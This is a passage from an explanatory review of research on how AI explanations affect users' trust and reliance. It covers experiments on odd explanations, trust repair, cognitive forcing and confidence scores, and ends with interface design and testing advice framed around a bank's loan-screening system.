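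In a 2022 follow-up, *It's Complicated*, Papenmeier and others again found that the effect of explanations on trust depended on the classifier's accuracy, and that the trust users reported did not match their behaviour.

### Expecting more mistakes than one has seen

Distrust of an explanation can spread to answers that people have not yet seen. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review a simulated classifier's labels for 40 pictures of cats and dogs. The students could easily tell whether each label was right. The classifier was right 95 percent of the time for half of the students and 70 percent for the others.

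A third of the students saw boxes drawn over distinctive features such as eyes, ears and paws. Another third saw boxes over the background or an indistinct patch of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or explanations, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. They also estimated the classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

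Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected the classifier to make more mistakes than it had made in front of them. They predicted significantly lower accuracy than both other groups, and their percentage estimates of accuracy were significantly lower than those of students who had seen no boxes. Explanation type accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in how far the predictions missed the true accuracy, and for 13 percent of the variation in the percentage estimates. In this experiment, explanations could lower students' opinion of the classifier, but even sensible boxes did not detectably raise it compared with no boxes.

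The students underestimated accuracy by Nourani and colleagues' measure, but they may have reasoned well. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could do well on 40 pictures and badly on dogs photographed indoors. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, so the boxes didn't show what any real model used, but the researchers acknowledge that a real model might use such regions. If an explanation accurately showed that a model did so, users would have good reason to expect more errors.

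*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether violated expectations explain the loss of trust. In the study, 218 people rated six job applicants using each applicant's CV and a score from an AI system. For three applicants, the score was 40 percent too low. People trusted the system less when its scores were wrong. Their sense that a score had violated their expectations statistically accounted for all of that drop in trust, but only part of the change in how closely they followed the scores.

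This fits the idea that users compare an AI's output with what they would have expected. However, the researchers measured violated expectations instead of varying them directly, and they gave them this central role only after departing from their preregistered plan. The result supports the account but doesn't show that surprise causes the distrust.

Half of the participants also saw explanations, and they stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who saw none. The explanations did not make wrong scores more surprising, contrary to what Hunsicker and colleagues had expected.

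### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Before explainable AI became a large field, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Their participants had seen the model make real errors, whereas an odd explanation is only indirect evidence of an error.

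The size of this effect probably depends on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments in which people reviewed an AI's output over three rounds. The AI was right 80 percent of the time in every round. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether it had found the human faces in photographs. Their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third, even though its actual accuracy stayed the same.

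In the other two experiments, the AI decided whether passages came from a computer science or a history textbook, and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. The researchers had corrupted the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. The highlights could therefore look absurd even when they accurately showed what the classifier had used. Yet people's estimates of its accuracy rose over the rounds, among 144 online workers and among 94 students who saw the passages in varying orders. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant over time.

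Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adapted their own ideas to the AI's reasoning. If so, repeated exposure can make users more tolerant of odd explanations even if the AI doesn't improve. But the faces and passages differed in several other ways, so the experiments don't show why estimates fell in one task and rose in the other.

First impressions also matter. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), participants checked whether cooks were following kitchen policies, using a tool that recognised actions and objects in cooking videos. Some began with policies that the tool handled well, and others with policies that exposed its weaknesses.

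People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, although they better understood what it could do. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the tool. The same review of earlier work describes an experiment in which early errors reduced reliance, while later errors did so only temporarily. A loan officer who sees an absurd chart on the first day may react more strongly than one who sees it after a year of sensible ones.

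*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that people's trust in a model and their willingness to follow it generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in each prediction. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025) adds that even small errors can erode trust in a system that performs well on average, particularly when the stakes are high.

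### Clinicians who stopped using the explanations

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) conclude that complex or contradictory explanations can undermine trust, though people in medicine have often assumed that explanations increase it. They screened 778 articles and found ten that tested the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported higher trust with explanations, three found no clear effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

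The evidence for this is limited. The studies included between two and 295 physicians, though one did not clearly report its number of participants, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody had critically evaluated whether the explanations were valid. A rise in trust could therefore mean that clinicians had recognised a good explanation or that a bad one had persuaded them.

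*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual clinicians more closely. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, which were at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in the first stage, with an AI's estimate in the second, and with its estimate and an explanation in the third.

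The explanations showed parts of the image beside similar parts of training images, with heatmaps. The model actually made its estimates by comparing parts of images in this way, and the four comparisons on screen covered about 80 percent of its reasoning on average. A poor match with the model's reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason clinicians found the explanations strange.

The AI's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could easily be due to chance. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. The rate at which clinicians agreed with the AI went from 70 to 73 percent. None of these last three changes was statistically significant.

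The clinicians behind these averages reacted very differently from one another. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped revealing its estimates. This person's agreement with the AI fell from 97 to 69 percent, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Their distrust of the explanations had spread to the answers. Another clinician did not find the explanations particularly useful, but thought that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was explanation enough. That clinician agreed with every estimate in both stages, so dropping the explanations did not reduce their trust in the answers.

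A third clinician said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement rose from 49 to 98 percent, and their error fell by 7.1 days. In general, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful were those whose accuracy improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted who they would be.

The clinicians also became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their average rating fell significantly, from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 afterwards, and the question concerned a whole type of technology. But with ten people, many questions and no comparison group, the result is fragile. The clinicians answered this question before the first stage and after the last, so something other than the explanations may have caused the drop.

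The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by following it more often. Clinicians who rejected its estimate fell back on estimating age by eye, which worked badly. Nicolson and colleagues point out that this method was unfamiliar to the clinicians, since sonographers normally take measurements.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's competence. Strong and colleagues use the term "trust collapse" for what two studies documented: trust fell sharply after clinicians saw errors, even though the AI was performing within expected bounds. They call for studies that follow clinicians over time in real workplaces. The three stages in Nicolson and colleagues'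 study are a start, but an officer or a clinician may use the same system for years.

### Repairing trust

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a failure, for example by apologising, explaining the error or announcing an update. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues studied people who used an automated aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in pictures. People who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Knowing the reason raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance did not justify them, which makes this kind of repair risky.

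The bank could similarly tell the officer that the charts sometimes misattribute a decision when two features are closely related. This may well be true, and it would give the officer a harmless reason for the red bar. But the warning would probably reassure the officer just as much if the screener were in fact using a wrong employment record.

Another approach is to let users correct the AI. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which even slight control over an imperfect algorithm made people more willing to use it, but their own experiments were less encouraging. In the face-detection task, they told some participants that the AI would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. Participants on average believed the claim to some extent, but it made no significant difference to their trust or their estimates of the AI's accuracy.

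Some participants in the same experiment redrew the boxes around faces instead of just marking each result right or wrong. They were more likely to think the AI had got worse. According to the paper's summary, correcting errors also lowered trust, but the trust ratings in this experiment did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing errors makes them more memorable.

When people could instead edit the list of words that explained a textbook classification, their trust neither rose nor fell. A correction button on the officer's chart might therefore help the bank find faults without increasing the officer's trust.

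None of these experiments damaged trust with a bad explanation and then tried to restore it. Some measured trust only once, at the end, and others studied wrong answers rather than bad explanations. It is still unknown whether an apology for a misleading chart would lead an officer to use the charts again.

### Whether losing trust is a mistake

Some researchers treat lost trust as a problem to prevent, because people who distrust an accurate AI give up its benefits. The clinician who stopped revealing the estimates is an example. Others, including Visser and colleagues, argue that a good explanation should lower trust when it exposes a bad answer. The kitchen study gives this view some support, since the people who thought less of the tool made fewer errors.

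These two cases differ in whether people did better by relying on themselves. But the outcome alone can't settle whether the loss of trust was reasonable, because someone can distrust a system for a bad reason and benefit by luck. That also depends on how strongly the odd explanation counts as evidence against the system.

As an invented example, suppose the loan officer thinks the screener is either sound, and right 90 percent of the time, or flawed, and right 60 percent of the time. The officer is 80 percent sure that it is sound, and so expects it to be right 84 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 percent of a sound screener's charts look odd, compared with 40 percent of a flawed one's. After one odd chart, the odds that the screener is sound fall from 4 to 1 to

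4 × (10 ÷ 40) = 1

or even odds, and the officer should now expect it to be right 75 percent of the time. This is a substantial loss of trust in the whole system after a single chart, and it is entirely reasonable.

An officer with more experience should react less to an odd chart. If a long record of good recommendations had made the officer 99 percent sure that the screener was sound, one odd chart would reduce this only to 96 percent. As with single answers, charts that look odd at random should not change the officer's trust in the screener.

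This calculation also helps identify reactions that are hard to justify. If the system has not changed, the same good and bad results should lead to the same opinion in any order. The order effect in the kitchen study therefore looks like a bias. But participants could explore the tool freely, so those who met its weaknesses first may have used it less and seen fewer of its strengths, which could justify a different opinion.

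Something similar could happen to the officer. In the example, each ordinary-looking chart multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so four in a row would more than restore the original confidence. But an officer who stops reading charts after the first odd one will never see those four. The officer could still recover some trust by learning how the loans turned out, but those results may take years to arrive.

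Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the ten clinical studies had tried to work out how much trust would be appropriate. Without that benchmark, a drop from 3.3 to 3.0 on a questionnaire could be an overreaction, a sensible correction or one that was too small.

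## Designing interfaces for explanations that may fail

The bank can't guarantee that every chart the loan officer sees will be right, but its software can test a chart before showing it, help the officer examine it, or give the officer something useful to do after rejecting it. Researchers have tried some of these measures on users, while others exist only as software or as suggestions at the end of a paper.

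### Checking the explanation before showing it

A program can check whether the red bar for employment stability describes the screener accurately by changing the employment entry and running the screener again. If the score barely moves, the program can remove the bar or mark it as doubtful. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes an AI agent that must check the claims in its written explanations against evidence from the model in this way.

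Such a check catches unfaithful explanations, but it doesn't catch a wrong employment record, because the screener really did use that figure and the bar passes the test. The extra checks take computing time, and experts have to decide which tests make sense in each new field. The paper also warns that "verified" does not mean complete, and that users may relax their oversight if an explanation looks authoritative. Its benchmark measures how faithful the explanations are, so it can't show whether people make better decisions with them.

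A program that detects a weak explanation can also try to improve it. Some neural networks produce explanations by estimating all the feature scores in one step, which is fast but sometimes inaccurate. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method that detects which estimates are likely to be poor and improves them with a slower calculation. The method improved the worst explanations in tests on two language models and on tabular data, but the tests did not involve users.

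Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose withholding the AI's whole output, including its answer, when its explanation is poor, and having a person make the decision. Their program, REX, learns from explanations that people have rated. It uses the feature scores, a measure of fidelity and a measure of how far different explanations of the same prediction can conflict to calculate a quality score, and withholds the output if that score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer poor explanations through but gives people more work.

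The researchers tested REX against the opinions of 175 people who knew football. Participants saw shots at goal, each with a model's estimate of the chance of scoring and a SHAP chart. Given one chart that people had rated well and one they had rated badly, REX scored the better-rated chart higher about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the model's own confidence gave 46 percent, so withholding only the uncertain predictions would not have removed the charts that people disliked. Nobody used REX to make decisions, so its effect on them is unknown.

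REX also learns partly from what people find plausible, so it might withhold a chart that accurately reflects a wrong employment record and looks odd as a result. This does little harm to the applicant if REX withholds the recommendation too, since the officer then decides from the file. Hiding only the chart would be worse, because the officer would see a wrong recommendation without the one sign of the error.

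### Making people think before they see the advice

An accurate explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely analyse individual explanations and instead form a general idea of how competent the AI is. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where tools such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick decisions and make people think.

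The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They chose each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and described four possible replacements. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so people could catch the error by comparing its list of recognised ingredients with the photograph.

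In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and explanation immediately, and one version added a note when the AI was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one asked people to decide first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed the advice only if they clicked a button. Each person used two designs, and some worked without the AI for part of the experiment.

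| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different wrong choice | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right choices, but people in the forcing designs still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI's advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than simply waiting.

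Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed with forcing. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79 percent of the time. Forcing therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer from the AI does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

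Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the ratings only partly support this. On five-point scales, trust was 3.9 with the ordinary designs and 3.7 with forcing, and willingness to use the system often was 3.8 and 3.6, with neither difference statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (3.0 compared with 2.6). The rest of the argument relies on correlations between trusting or liking the system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. These correlations don't show that forcing made people like the system less, because people who trust an AI more may follow more of its mistakes.

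The researchers also checked whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy demanding thought, which they measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of getting both ingredients right from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy such thought. Among the others, the rate rose only from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Both groups gained a lot on the first choice alone, so the inequality depends on the measure used.

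Later studies suggest that the form of cognitive forcing matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. However, participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Combining the two kinds of question may have been ineffective or even harmful.

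*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* instead tested explanations with a part left out, so that people had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting short texts (210 people). But *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to accept the AI's output, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts. A loan officer who has to enter a first decision on forty applications a day may start entering them without thinking. The bank could require the step only for large loans or for charts that fail a check, although none of these experiments tested that.

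### Telling people how good an explanation is

An interface can also show a weak explanation with a warning. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believing without Seeing*, using AI models that answer questions about images. They wanted to help people who can't see the image, such as blind users, decide whether to believe the answer.

The software calculates two scores. For the first, it turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, has another AI model answer them, and takes the share of yes answers. The paper calls this "visual fidelity", but it measures factual accuracy. The second score, contrastiveness, is

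support for the AI's answer ÷ total support for all the possible answers

where "support" is the probability, as estimated by another model, that an answer follows from the explanation.

In one example, the AI said a photograph was taken at noon when it was taken in the afternoon. Half of the details in the explanation were correct, so the first score was 0.50. The explanation's support was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost zero for the other two options, so the second score was about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a clear warning.

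In each version of the study, 30 participants saw a question, the AI's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. On general-knowledge questions about pictures, adding the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered overreliance by 15.4 points, compared with the explanation alone. Participants who saw the real scores also did better than those who saw random numbers, so the benefit came from the information in the scores and not just from seeing a number.

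People responded in much the same way when the researchers renamed the score "AI confidence". They were evidently following the number, so a misleading score would mislead them. For one of the three AI models, the combined score on photographs taken by blind people averaged slightly *lower* for right answers than for wrong ones. He, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this mainly to an answer key that rejected some valid answers. They acknowledge that users might rely too much on the scores, and they call for extensive testing with blind people.

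A general warning during training seems to do less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI assessments of skin marks. Each assessment came with a saliency map and a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model. One group first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction and the explanation, even though the skin was the same.

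This group rated individual cases differently from people who saw no examples in training, but the differences were inconsistent across measures. The type of training explained about 3 percent of the variation in how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, while the set of cases they saw explained about 31 percent. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that people's trust became better matched to performance over the 15 cases. They collected only ratings, so the warning's effect on decisions is unknown.

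*Transferable XAI* (2026) suggests a simpler label for explanations whose feature scores don't add up to the model's output. If the bars on the officer's chart totalled 8 points and the screener's score was 9.5, an extra row would show the missing 1.5. The researchers did not test this layout. It would work for an approximation such as LIME. Exact SHAP scores always add up to the model's output, so the row would show zero even when two features matter only in combination and the chart doesn't show it.

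### Showing how sure the AI is

Many interfaces show the AI's confidence in its answer, which is easier to calculate than the quality of an explanation. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) tested what explanations add to this confidence information. The study asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's output, and could then revise their answer. After 12 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 more, chosen so that the model was right on 75 percent of them.

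One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence. A third group saw both of these and how often the model was right when it predicted a low or a high salary. The fourth group saw all of this plus SHAP charts for the individual case and for the model as a whole.

Showing the model's confidence along with its prediction brought people's accuracy significantly above the model's 75 percent, which the prediction alone did not do. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it helped people understand the model. When asked which feature had mattered most for a particular person, 64 percent of those who had seen explanations answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. Those who had seen explanations were also better at predicting the model's output and at saying what would change it.

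But explanations did not help people detect the model's errors on the two questions that tested this. When both the person and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly after people saw the model's output, and the fall was significant only in the group with explanations. An explanation may therefore help someone who wants to know how a model works without helping someone who only needs to decide whether to accept an answer.

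The third group's extra figures seemed to make people more selective. The screen showed that the model was right 91 percent of the time when it predicted a low salary and 59 percent when it predicted a high one. When people in this group were unsure and the model's confidence was high, they switched to its low-salary predictions 89 percent of the time and its high-salary predictions 41 percent of the time. Among people who saw only the model's confidence, the rates were 60 and 57 percent. These subsets are small, and the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

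The screen also described those figures incorrectly. The paper calls them recall, the share of people in each salary group whom the model classifies correctly, but the screen described them as the share of the model's predictions that were correct, a different quantity. A warning about reliability can itself be inaccurate, and users here had no way to notice.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments on loan applications and job candidates, with 242 participants in total. When the AI was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were nearly three times as high if it reported high confidence. This may be partly because the cases the AI was confident about were easier for people too. Earlier research reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found that confidence scores made people more selective but didn't improve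 their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature scores made people who enjoy demanding thought more likely to copy its answer and other people less likely to. This finding is based on only 133 decisions, and one might expect the opposite from Buçinca and colleagues' results.

Confidence scores also fail to warn people when an AI is confident but wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing the AI's uncertainty scores. In 30 responses to wrong predictions, they agreed with the AI 12 times. Half of the 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty scores. The loan screener could similarly give a high confidence score to a recommendation based on the wrong employment record.

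*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedged language made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, without making them more accurate. An interface that adds "this may be wrong" to everything doesn't help people decide what to doubt.

Papantonis and Belle suggest telling users how robust an explanation is, because a small change in the input can produce a very different one. They expect this to make people more sceptical and reduce overreliance, but they left it for future research. The training warning that Ventura and colleagues tested is similar, and its weak results are a reason for caution.

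### Giving people something to check

The officer can judge the red bar much faster if the employment record appears beside it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12 percent. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched, which conflicts with Cau and Spano's results. Evidence that a person can look up may matter more in answering questions than in judging applicants, where no single fact decides the outcome.

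The bank can also shorten the chart. *Selective Explanations* (2023), which shares only its main title with the 2024 paper, used people's input to select which parts of an explanation to emphasise. When cases were chosen at random, this reduced overreliance and raised accuracy to about 75 percent, although people worked no faster. The risk is that people select what looks sensible to them. They might remove the bar for employment stability, which would make the chart more plausible and hide the faulty record.

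If the screener writes its reasons as text, a program could compare the sentences and highlight any that conflict. Many readers miss such contradictions, so this could help. But readers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and the follow-up had to find the contradictions themselves, so the effect of highlighting them is still unknown. The program would also highlight contradictions in explanations of right answers, and readers might then reject those answers. The label should therefore read "these two statements conflict" rather than "this answer is unreliable".

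Links to sources, similar past cases and arguments on both sides also give users something to compare with the AI's answer. They take time to read, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment most people never clicked a link. Showing the relevant line of the source on screen would at least let users see it without clicking.

### After the user has doubts

An officer may think the red bar is wrong but have no objection to the recommendation. Separate buttons for "this explanation looks wrong" and "this answer looks wrong" could record that distinction, which a single "report a problem" button can't. Participants in the football study answered separate questions about the prediction and its explanation, and could mark individual features they thought the chart had misused. They marked an average of 1.8 features in charts they rated badly and 0.7 in charts they rated well. The bank could use similar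 marks to decide which bars to investigate.

The bank's technical staff can then run checks the officer can't, such as rerunning the screener with a different employment entry or examining the repayment records of similar applicants. These checks help them find out which of the four causes described earlier made the chart look wrong, but they take staff time and mostly benefit later applicants. Officers may also file reports that have little to do with the explanation, since Martens and colleagues warn that people can use a bad explanation as an excuse to discard an answer they dislike for other reasons. The football study did not test whether separate reports improve decisions.

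Meanwhile, the officer still has to decide the application, so the screen could offer the original employment record, or let the officer correct the entry and run the screener again. Letting the officer correct the entry deals directly with a data error. But an officer could also keep changing entries until the screener's result matched their own judgment, so the bank should record every change and require evidence for it.

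The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly and disregard, override or reverse it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

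### The case against explaining

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue for replacing the whole approach of using a second program to construct explanations afterwards to increase users' trust in an opaque model. They do not object to models simple enough for experts to read directly, or to using explanation tools to find faults.

They argue that if the second program matched the model completely, people could understand the model through it, and the model would no longer be opaque. If it doesn't match completely, they argue, the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows how faithful it is. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems, which concluded that most gave shallow explanations. According to the review, people understood an AI best when they and the system could adapt to each other, but few systems allowed this.

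They propose instead that experts in each field test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well. People could then rely on an AI because of its record, as they do with many things whose workings they don't understand.

The dilemma applies to a chart that sums up a complicated model in a few bars, but not to every explanation. "With two more years of employment, the screener would have approved this application" reveals very little about the model as a whole, but a program can check it by running the screener once. Certification is also limited, because if a certified screener is right on 90 percent of applications, the officer still needs some way to recognise the other 10 percent.

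In maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that some explanations reduce overreliance on AI. They suggest that many explanations in earlier studies failed to do so partly because they did not make the AI's answer much easier to check. On this view, designers should improve explanations rather than abandon them.

These positions share an emphasis on verification. The highlighted route in the mazes didn't show how the AI had found it, but people could use it to check the suggested exit themselves. Afroogh and colleagues would instead have experts verify the system as a whole. The experiments give more support to explanations that help people check an answer than to those that only describe the model. But the bank's technical staff still need faithful descriptions of the model, because they can't repair it by looking at one applicant's file.

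### How to test an interface

A bank that wants to know whether its new screen works should do more than ask the officers if they like it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) studied a program that taught people chess and argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise satisfaction, whatever their quality. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong choice of ingredient.

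A better test would combine right and wrong answers with good and bad explanations, using past applications whose outcomes the bank knows.

| AI's answer | Explanation | A good response | The failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Accept the answer | Rejecting it anyway |
| Right | Bad | Accept the answer on other evidence | Rejecting the answer along with the explanation |
| Wrong | Good | Reject the answer on other evidence | Accepting it because the explanation is convincing |
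| Wrong | Bad | Treat the explanation as a warning | Accepting the answer without noticing |

The bank should run this test once for each kind of fault. To test fidelity, the bank needs a model whose workings it knows, like the simulated classifier that Baer and colleagues used, and should include several degrees of error. To test factual accuracy, it can put a wrong figure in the explanation and leave the right one in the file. The test also needs a comparison group that sees no explanations.

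Putting equal numbers of cases in the four rows makes comparison easy, but it removes the natural link between odd explanations and wrong answers. The bank should therefore weight the results by how often each combination occurs in practice. In an earlier example, the AI was right in 80 of 100 cases, and odd explanations accompanied 8 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones. The weights for the four rows would be 72, 8, 8 and 12 percent.

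Officers should record a first decision before they see the recommendation, so that the bank can count how often they switch. Agreement alone is not enough to show that people relied on the model. In Papantonis and Belle's study, people rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29 percent of the cases where they agreed with the model. But asking for a first decision is also one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, so it may change the behaviour the bank wants to measure. A second group should see everything at once, as officers normally would, so that the bank can compare the two groups' final accuracy.

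It is similarly hard to find out whether officers read the chart. If they have to click a button to see it, the bank gets a clear record of who opened it, but a button can itself make people think harder. It is less intrusive to show the chart to everyone, record how long it stays in view, and occasionally ask afterwards which factor had the longest bar. The bank should also ask officers whether they used the chart.

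Trust and satisfaction ratings are still worth collecting alongside data on switching, to show whether officers are likely to keep using the system. In Papantonis and Belle's study, when people switched to the model's prediction, their trust ratings were only about 6 percent higher, while their reliance ratings were 33 percent higher. Having officers review a final set of applications without the AI would show whether they had learned anything false from the bad explanations.

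Such a test has to be fairly large. Suppose that officers switch in about 40 percent of disagreements and the bank wants to detect a change of 10 percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1², or 384 disagreements for each version of the screen, in each row of the table. If officers disagree with the screener on one application in four, that means about 1,500 applications per row and version. The bank actually needs more than this, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.
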